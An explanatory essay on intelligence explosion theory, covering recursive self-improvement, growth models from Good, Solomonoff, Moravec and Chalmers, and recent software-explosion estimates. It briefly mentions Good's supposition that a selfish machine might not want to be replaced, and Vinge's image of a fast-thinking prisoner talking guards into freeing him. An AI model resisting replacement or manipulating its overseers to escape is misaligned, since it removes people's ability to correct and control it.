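# Continuous computing, self-programming and the feedback loop toward superintelligence

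## Faster machines, continuous machines and self-programming machines

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives its own progress so quickly that years of advances happen in months or less. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. A popular version of the argument starts from the facts that computers can work day and night and that programs can change programs, including themselves. From these, people conclude that machines will improve themselves faster and faster until they reach superintelligence, an intellect far above the best humans in nearly every domain.

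For decades, mostly philosophers and futurists discussed this topic, but companies now plan for it too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate the research as well.

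The popular version conflates three properties that a machine can have separately. A faster machine finishes the same program sooner, a continuous machine runs it without breaks, and a self-programming machine changes its own program.

A program that tests settings for a small AI model at a rate of one an hour can test two an hour on a chip twice as fast. On the original chip, running all week instead of forty hours lets it test 168 settings instead of 40, or 4.2 times as many. Each of these gains happens only once, because there are no more hours in the week to use and the program is no better at choosing settings than before. If the program rewrites its own method of choosing and finds in ten tries what used to take a hundred, that gain is different, because the next rewrite starts from the better program.

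Speed gains can also compound if fast machines are used to design faster ones. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion". In *The Singularity* (2010), he treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion and assumes that added speed alone does not count as added intelligence.

In practice the distinction is less clear. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes work in which a language model that spent more computation on searching and revising its answers could beat a larger model. A faster chip allows more of this searching and revising in the same time. But more running time does not always help. The survey also describes the well-known finding that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and further passes can make their answers worse.

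### What a machine can change

For this argument, self-programming means that a machine changes the code, data or trained values that produce its own behaviour or its successor's. Including successors makes this broader than what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008, which was an AI that edits the algorithm it is running on, "rewriting your own source code in RAM". Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that current systems have no special insight into their own workings. When they do AI research, they may mostly select data, tune parameters and improve training exercises, much as human researchers do, and often for a model other than themselves.

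A present-day AI system has at least five parts that a person or another AI can alter:

- The trained weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that fix how the model responds. An AI can shift them by running further training, though neither it nor anyone else can read them as one reads code.
- The training code is ordinary software: the learning procedure, and the programs that spread the work over many chips.
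- The data are the examples the model learns from, which now include problems and solutions that models generate for themselves.
- The scaffold (also called the harness) is the code, tools, memory and instructions around the model. It turns a model that answers once into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, reading the result and acting again.
- The chips are the hardware underneath. An AI can help to design better ones or to improve the factory process, which changes the machine and leaves the program alone.

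These changes differ a lot in how soon they bring benefits, and also in how long they last. Chan and colleagues note that a lab can use improved software for research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and build. The scaffold is the easiest part for an agent to rewrite, since it is text and code that the agent can open, and changes to it accumulate indefinitely. Weight updates made during use last for a session, as Chen and colleagues describe them, and a corrected answer is lost when the task ends.

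Chen and colleagues also include the evaluator, the test, checker or judge that decides whether one version is better than another, among the things an AI can change. A system that rewrites its own definition of "better" no longer has a fixed outside standard to improve against, and this is where they draw their main dividing line between bounded and open-ended self-refinement.

### One trip round the development cycle

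In the idea stage, a researcher or an agent might suspect that a model would learn more from the same data if the examples came in a different order.

The lab next runs small experiments, training some small models with the new order and some without, and compares the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests each new release with a miniature version of this stage. Staff give the model a short program that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model edits the program, times it and tries again. Experiments of all sizes use most of a lab's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% to training that did not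 directly shape the weights of any public product.

If the idea survives, it goes into a full-size training run, which can take three months or more. Staff and automated checks then measure what the new model can do, look for dangerous behaviour and decide where the company may use it. Finally, the new model works on the next cycle by proposing ideas, writing training code and running experiments, which turns a sequence of products into a feedback loop.

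Some improvements skip part of the feedback loop. A better scaffold needs no new training run, and a lab can improve the same model repeatedly with further training after the main run. The generation time, or the time one pass through the loop takes, therefore depends heavily on which part of the system is changing.

### Steady, exponential and super-exponential growth

A loop of this kind can produce quite different curves. Let the ability of the first system be 1, and write down the ability after each trip:

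- Steady growth: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Each trip adds the same amount.
- Exponential growth: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Each trip multiplies by the same factor.
- Super-exponential growth: 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024. The factor itself rises, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16.

AI has already seen exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for the main phase of training cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third every year. But inputs were growing exponentially too, with staff at the leading labs roughly doubling or tripling each year and the total stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

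Their test comes down to one number. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Raise *A* by 1%, hold the outside inputs fixed, and see by what percentage the speed of improvement in *A* rises. If the speed rises by less than 1%, the growth rate falls over time and progress fizzles. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If it rises by more than 1%, every advance lifts the growth rate itself. When that percentage is a constant *p*, the rule is

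d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *k* is a constant that sets the pace. With *p* = 2, for instance, a doubling of *A* makes *A* grow four times as fast in absolute terms and twice as fast in percentage terms. Nothing guarantees that *p* stays put, though. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of model-building until some other part holds everything back.

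For any *p* above 1, the equation makes *A* reach infinity at a finite date. This is singular growth, a much stronger claim than super-exponential growth. The two are easy to confuse because the usual equation produces both, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates them. If each trip in the third series above takes a year, the numbers become extremely large but are finite in every year. To reach infinity, the trips must also get shorter and shorter. In a toy model from 1985 by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, digital researchers run on the chips they improve. If their first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and after four years they have made infinitely many doublings. Hardly anyone expects growth to actually reach infinity, and modellers generally assume that some limit would prevent this.

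The type of growth also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so a claim that AI is "accelerating" means little without a stated measure.

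### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term with at least three meanings. Some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reporting in May on Anthropic's research plans, used it for AI that merely helps speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added that no such system existed yet. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses it for runaway growth, which requires that models keep producing further models, that each generation bring a bigger gain than the last, and that friction not wear the process down.

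Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, so it had clearly begun under the first definition, but not under Anthropic's. Lambert accepts that AI has become central to AI development, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic essay, soon afterwards split the term into a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs become steadily more productive. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes this distinction in a list of dated definitions since Good, most of which were adopted only by the people who coined them. The confusion was bad enough that researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, stopped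 using the term in a technical sense.

The loosest meaning can fairly be criticized for covering too much. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that nearly any technology contributes to its own improvement in some such way. The stricter meanings have a worse fault, because they encourage people to treat full automation and runaway growth as one event. A fully automated laboratory would still slow down if new ideas became harder to find quickly enough, and a laboratory that still employs people could speed up year after year if its machines multiplied the work of an unchanged staff. So it is clearer to keep the term broad and give the stronger claims their own names. From here on, recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, whatever share of the work people keep and whether the gains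 grow or fade.

### What an unbroken loop requires

A loop is unbroken when no step waits for a person or an outside input. This differs from continuous running. Agents can work through the night, finish an experiment at 2 a.m. and then sit idle until someone approves the next one at 9 a.m. Anthropic has already had a similar delay, as human review became a bottleneck when its models produced more code. The outside input could be a delivery of chips, a new power supply or a measurement from a biology laboratory. A three-month training run slows the loop but doesn't break it.

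Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of human involvement in self-programming. At the first, a person reviews each change. At the second, an automatic signal such as a test suite evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what goes into use. At the third, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected belong to the second level. Work inside the leading labs may be further along, since outsiders see only what the labs publish.

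Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could keep such a loop from taking off: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Cunningham and colleagues raise a further possibility, that AI becomes very good at improving algorithms, where a machine can check the result cheaply, without becoming much better at the many other things people want done. A large speed-up in AI research could happen even if some of these problems proved serious. The old conclusion, in which machines improve faster and faster on their own until they are far beyond human intelligence, requires five premises:

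1. Machines can do every step of the development cycle, including the choice of what to work on.
2. Each gain in ability helps to produce the next gain by more than the difficulty of finding it rises.
3. Compute and data do not run short.
4. The loop gets quicker, or the gains from each trip get larger.
5. What grows is general intelligence, with no low ceiling on it.

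## The view that the loop follows once machines match their designers

The people who first made this argument did not set out its premises one by one. They mostly expected the loop to start by itself once a machine could do its designers' work, because a more intelligent machine would produce better designs and a faster one would produce them sooner.

### Good's inference

Good (1965) gave the first reason in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design machines better than people do, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good had been just as sure in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that an explosion "will clearly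 occur" once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one.

A machine that can design better machines than people can might not be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers argues that it can if people designed it, because it is then one of the machines people are able to design, and it can improve on the best of those. Its successor can do the same by the same reasoning. But this works only if a better designer can reach designs that a worse one never would. If the machine is better only because it is quicker and cheaper, it may just arrive at the same best design sooner.

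Good's "unquestionably" rests on several other unstated assumptions. He compares the machine with one person at a time, but whole industries design computers, and a machine could outdo each engineer without outdoing all of them together. He also assumes that somebody would build what the machine could design, which takes factories, electricity, money and the will to go ahead. Finally, he assumes that the improvements do not shrink, though his premises allow the second machine to be 10% better than the first, the third 1% better than the second and the fourth 0.1% better than the third.

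Good (1962) was more careful in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He admitted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something much better, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, partly because the size of the human head has a more ordinary explanation, which is that people with bigger heads would be top-heavy. An editor of the volume warned that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good AI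 for a long time.

Good used "explosive" to mean only that science would move far faster than ever before, which requires neither singular nor super-exponential growth. He guessed the date would be 1978, and in 1965 he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. The missed dates do not count against his inference, which is about what happens after such a machine exists.

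Good's definition of his machine supplies parts of two of the five premises that the old conclusion needs. The machine can do all the thinking in the development cycle, and its intelligence is general. He gives no reason to expect that gains will outpace the rising difficulty of finding them, that compute and data will last, or that the loop will get quicker.

### The sum that comes to four years

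The argument from speed at least has numbers. Its best-known version is in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Chalmers quotes. Human engineers had been doubling the speed of computers every two years. AIs that took over the job would still need two years of *their* time per doubling, so each doubling would halve the calendar time of the next:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

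The time left until the four-year mark always equals the latest term in the sum, so the total gets arbitrarily close to four years but never passes it. After ten doublings, the machines would be about a thousand times as fast, and a day and a half would remain. Yudkowsky used the hardware trends of the time to estimate a date of 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and, as Chalmers notes, stopped endorsing the estimate.

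An objection came in the same year. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996), in an email to the list, replied that "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. (Moore's Law is the long-running trend for computer power to double every couple of years.)

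The reply assumes what Hanson was questioning, because recursive Moore's Law holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work as the one before. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the last, the doubling times shrink more slowly and add up to eight years. If each takes twice as much work, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did with human engineers. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, disputed the starting trend as well. He thought computing was already close to saturation, with memory bandwidth hardly rising.

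The four-year sum often goes under Solomonoff's name too, but the model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more gradual, because his machines become cheaper and more numerous. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

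d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

In the first equation, the same amount of money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would halve that cost every four years.

With *R* = 1, the yearly budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, and *c* reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. This takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21.5 years with a hundredth. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because falling costs soon matter more than spending.

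Solomonoff predicted a research community about a hundred times larger after the eleven years, rather than an actual infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He also recognized the model's greatest weakness, which was that costs had kept falling only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His second equation assumes, like Yudkowsky's sum, that a community of a given size always needs the same time for the next halving.

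In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked out how far such assumptions could be weakened before growth no longer became infinite in a finite time. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. For example, a better sorting method might halve the computation needed, and a better chip layout might double what the chip could do. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker links. Growth was merely exponential if computing power rose in proportion to knowledge, but it still became infinite in a finite time if computing power rose as the square of knowledge. The square is plausible because computing power rises that way when the number of computers and the power of each both rise in proportion to knowledge.

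Any power above 1 makes growth reach infinity in a finite time, but Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that this can take a long time. If growth starts at 100% a year, it takes 10 years with a power of 1.1 and 100 years with a power of 1.01.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* restates his threshold in terms of generations, and it is surprisingly low. For all the generations together to take a finite time, machine speed has to grow only slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number. The first generation might last two years, with later ones shortening in proportion to the machines' speed. If the hundredth machine is 100 times as fast as the first and the thousandth 1,000 times as fast, then 100 generations take about 10 years, 1,000 take about 15, and the total grows without limit. If speed instead grows with the square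 of the generation number, so that the hundredth machine is 10,000 times as fast, all the generations together take only 3.3 years.

The speed version requires the whole process of producing each machine, including the factory work, to speed up along with the chips. Each machine doesn't have to be twice as fast as the last. In the squared case, the improvement from one machine to the next has fallen to 2% by the hundredth generation, and the sum is still finite.

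### Why speed alone seemed too little

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that a fast mind was the important case. He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". Such a mind could still be formidable. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would probably find some "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set him free. But Vinge thought strong superhumanity would be something else. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He added that the result might be different if someone had "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first.

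Self-programming was supposed to do the rewiring. *Singularity Analysis* (1998), another of Yudkowsky's early texts, describes a "seed AI" that enhances itself and whose progress depends on its intelligence, efficiency and power. The AI can work on its own program immediately, but its power, meaning the hardware it runs on, is fixed or capped in the short term and rises only after months, through Moore's Law. Yudkowsky was less confident here than in the four-year calculation, and accepted that the process could hit a bottleneck, possibly right at the human level.

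The dog is an imperfect comparison because, unlike the machine in the argument, it cannot do AI research. A thousand years of human research produces a great deal of insight, and if some of that research is on the machine's own program, extra speed leads to better thinking. Still, the dog does illustrate that a mind needs some minimum ability before it can start improving itself. Solomonoff mentioned two programs that seemed to fall short of that minimum. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko did well in several problem areas but had not devised good rules of thumb for itself.

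Vinge also wrote that if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, performance would level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway.

Chalmers gives an example in which self-programming increases both speed and intelligence. Within two years of its own time, each machine builds another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. At that rate, reaching a hundred times the starting intelligence takes 49 generations. If every generation took two calendar years, this would take nearly a century. But because each machine is twice as fast as the last, each generation takes half as long, and all 49 fit into four years.

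### Chalmers's three premises

The most careful version of the case is also from Chalmers, who wanted opponents to have to name the step they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

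1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even a rather slow loop would make him right. All three premises also carry the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

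Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and that observers exist only on planets where that luck occurred. Chalmers agreed in his reply to commentators to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

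The second premise requires that people first build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Neither is brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

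The third premise restates Good's inference as a mathematical induction. Let *δ* be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every machine in the series creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least *δ*, then enough repetitions will reach AI++. For this step, Chalmers needs a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a hundred steps are enough for superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for those hundred steps.

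Chalmers shows that the induction does not require general intelligence. It also works for any single capacity *G* that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, provided that some capacity *H* that people care about rises with it. This version fits present-day AI better than Good's all-round machine does. But it makes growth in *G* and growth in *H* separate conclusions, because programming ability could explode while scientific judgement or political skill rose only a little.

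Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into three groups:

- Structural obstacles prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- Correlation obstacles leave the self-amplifying capacity without much connection to the capacities that matter.
- Manifestation obstacles, his defeaters, keep people or machines from using the capacity they have. Some are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational: people or machines may not want to build a successor, or may actively stop others from building one.

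He considers the motivational defeaters the most likely, and diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles.

"Absent defeaters" makes the argument easier to defend but less informative. A shortage of resources counts as a defeater, so Chalmers mostly sets aside the premise that compute and data will not run short. He acknowledges that most feedback loops in nature fade for lack of resources such as energy, but says only that foreseeable energy supplies will probably be enough for many generations of AI+ and that the machines are likely to find more.

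### Whether each step is as large as the last

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the induction in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), arguing that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because every step has to be at least *δ*. His logic is right, but his argument then depends entirely on the claim that a successor better by *δ* will always follow, and only the proportionality thesis supports that claim.

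Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns shows that Good's premises can all be true without an explosion. Suppose that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series can design a better one, as Good said, but the combined gains never take the machines more than about 21% above the starting level.

Chalmers thinks the steps are more likely to grow than to shrink. He argues that even among humans, small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who gave the world the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. This is decent evidence that ability matters a lot when a big discovery is within reach, but much weaker evidence that the next discovery will be within reach too. Many of Turing's successors have been brilliant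 and had far better tools, but they have also faced harder problems.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" replaces the four-year sum with the economic question of how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI can invest its mental work in getting more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms, all of which let it do more mental work. In Chalmers's shrinking series, each gain produces another half as large, so the process dies out. If each gain produces another at least as large, the gains do not shrink. A nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold. It dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows if each causes slightly more.

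Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns can stay high is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection is unlikely to have kept favouring more of it if the benefits had been falling steeply. This counts against a sharp limit just below the human level. It supports the loop less directly, because the benefit was having more surviving children rather than being able to design a better brain. Evolution also did not get smarter as brains grew, so larger brains did not improve the process that produced them. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and specify which curves the historical record rules out.

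Computer chess is one such record. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, used it to test Good's inference. Over more than thirty years, exponential growth in computing power and similar growth in the performance of algorithms raised the programs' Elo ratings only linearly, which seems to count against the inference. But the growth is linear only because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Chalmers concedes more generally that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps its logarithm, on which it fails. So "each step is as large as the last" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale. It is more useful to ask whether the machines would reach a level that anyone would call superintelligent, and how long that would take.

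Chess programs also do not design their successors, and chips mostly do not either. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or else sealed boxes containing computers from 2018. He doubts that progress would fall all the way back to the 1998 rate with the older computers or speed up tenfold with the newer ones, since the engineers' brains would be the same. Critics of the loop also rely on cases in which the inventors stay much the same, as Hanson does in *Fund UberTool?* when he observes that bursts of mutual improvement among tools usually run out quickly. Such records can show how fast problems get harder, but the proportionality thesis also depends on how much more research a better machine can do, which nobody could measure until machines began to do some of the research.

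## The view that automated software research is enough

Researchers now argue that once AI systems do AI research, better software alone could drive an intelligence explosion on existing chips. This version of the argument doesn't need somebody to build what the machine designs, as Good's did, or a new generation of chips for every term, as the four-year sum did.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this version in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI becomes able to do every task in AI research while the stock of hardware stays the same. Further progress then has to come from software, meaning everything except the chips: learning algorithms, network designs, data, scaffolds and prompts. They hold hardware fixed to answer sceptics who thought that chip factories would limit progress, but they expect it to grow and think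 that growth would make an explosion more likely.

Chan and colleagues made the same case in September 2026. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the two papers are not independent support for each other. Chan and colleagues are far more cautious than Good, who wrote "unquestionably". They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude only that a software-driven explosion is possible.

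### Software, chip technology and chip factories

AI could also improve its own hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ mainly in how soon AI benefits from its own work.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, less for changes made after training | About 50% |
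| Chip technology | All research at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring a new technique into the factories, then perhaps a year to print as many chips as already exist | About 65% |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, including the mining | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

The percentages are rough judgements. They apply only if AI already does all the work in the second column and neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

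The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and chip factories, is the most likely to speed up. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories require, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in robot design adds to that. Twice as much research effort won't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams who discover the same algorithm have achieved hardly more than one.

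Software would probably still come first. The work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data they need. Chip researchers work at other companies, learn much of what they know by apprenticeship, and have to run their experiments in the physical world. Chip production would come last, because it needs advanced robots.

The loops can also reinforce each other. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. In one of their scenarios, the software loop quickly improves AI about a thousandfold and then slows down, and progress speeds up again only after more and better chips arrive. So if the software argument fails, the old conclusion might still come true, but later and more gradually.

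### The condition for a runaway

The case for the software loop rests on an equation that economists use for technological progress in general. It comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Chan and colleagues write it as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*E*<sup>*λ*</sup>,

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* is the return to labour: doubling the labour multiplies the speed of progress by 2<sup>*λ*</sup>. The exponent *β* measures rising difficulty. If the labour stays the same, each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>*β*</sup> times as long as the one before.

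While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers, and a company that wants more labour has to hire. Full automation changes this. Suppose *A* measures how efficiently an AI researcher runs. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so *E* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Putting this into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>,

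and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>.

The growth rate rises with *A* only if *λ* is larger than *β*. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

*r* = *λ*/*β*.

This is the earlier rule d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup> with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Each doubling of software quality makes the next one 2<sup>*β*</sup> times as hard and the workforce 2<sup>*λ*</sup> times as productive. Progress accelerates if the productivity effect is stronger (*r* above 1) and fades if the difficulty effect is stronger (*r* below 1).

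Researchers can also estimate the ratio *r* before AI takes over their work. When research labour grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software quality eventually grows *r* times as fast. If the number of researchers had long grown by 20% a year and software quality by 30%, *r* would be roughly 1.5. This is an advance on Chalmers's proportionality thesis because records of human research can provide evidence for or against the loop. The inference holds only if *λ* and *β* stay about the same when millions of machines replace a few thousand people.

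### Tenfold speed in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% (2<sup>−0.39</sup>) as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. The next eight take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months.

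The nine doublings take about 17 months in total. Software is then 512 times as good as at the start and is improving a little more than ten times as fast. At that speed, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If the same series goes on forever, its sum is

4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months.

In the model, AI takes 17 months to become 512 times as good and less than two more to become infinitely good, so the model has to fail before the nineteenth month. According to Chan and colleagues, it would fail because some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware can run only so fast, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. They add that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year. The model may fail even sooner, since from the third doubling onward each doubling takes less time than a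 large training run does today.

The outcome depends heavily on when *r* drops below 1. If that happened after five doublings, progress would peak at slightly less than four times its starting speed, after about 14 months. That would be a dramatic change for the AI industry, but a much smaller one than the example suggests.

The input *λ* = 1.40 is also odd. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists normally assume that *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplication among the frictions. Only the ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the timing depends on both *r* and *λ*. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

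For comparison, Forethought describes a case with *r* = 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first again takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 6.1 and 8.2 months. Software is only eight times as good after almost 19 months, about when the other curve reaches infinity. Forethought's best guess for *r* on fixed hardware is between about 0.5 and 2, which allows for both outcomes.

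Progress that eventually fades can still be fast at first. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, as though the machines were no more productive than the people they replaced. Forethought instead expects the large number of AI researchers to cut the doubling time to a month or two immediately. Starting from one month, even with *r* = 0.7, successive doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which is roughly a 30-fold improvement in less than a year. Forethought thinks this may be similar to how much the best AI systems were improving each year in 2025 with the help of new chips. The slowdown becomes obvious only in later years.

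### Twenty million researchers

How large the first jump would be depends on how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues estimate this from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

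10<sup>13</sup> / (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>,

or 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies now employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It is also based on how much the models wrote in a working day, which may be far less than they would need to write to match an expert's day of work. And it includes all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which the company would have to take from its customers.

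Forethought is more careful about how much computing power the AI would need. The first AI able to do all of the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, so research capacity would hardly jump at first. That limit would not last long if efficiency kept improving. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current pace, an automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

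They also argue that the size of the workforce matters. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if the companies had only a tenth of their researchers, so ten times as many should speed it up a lot. The first claim is convincing, but the second does not follow from it. A laboratory that lost most of its staff would leave chips idle, but with ten times the staff, the researchers might all be waiting for the same chips.

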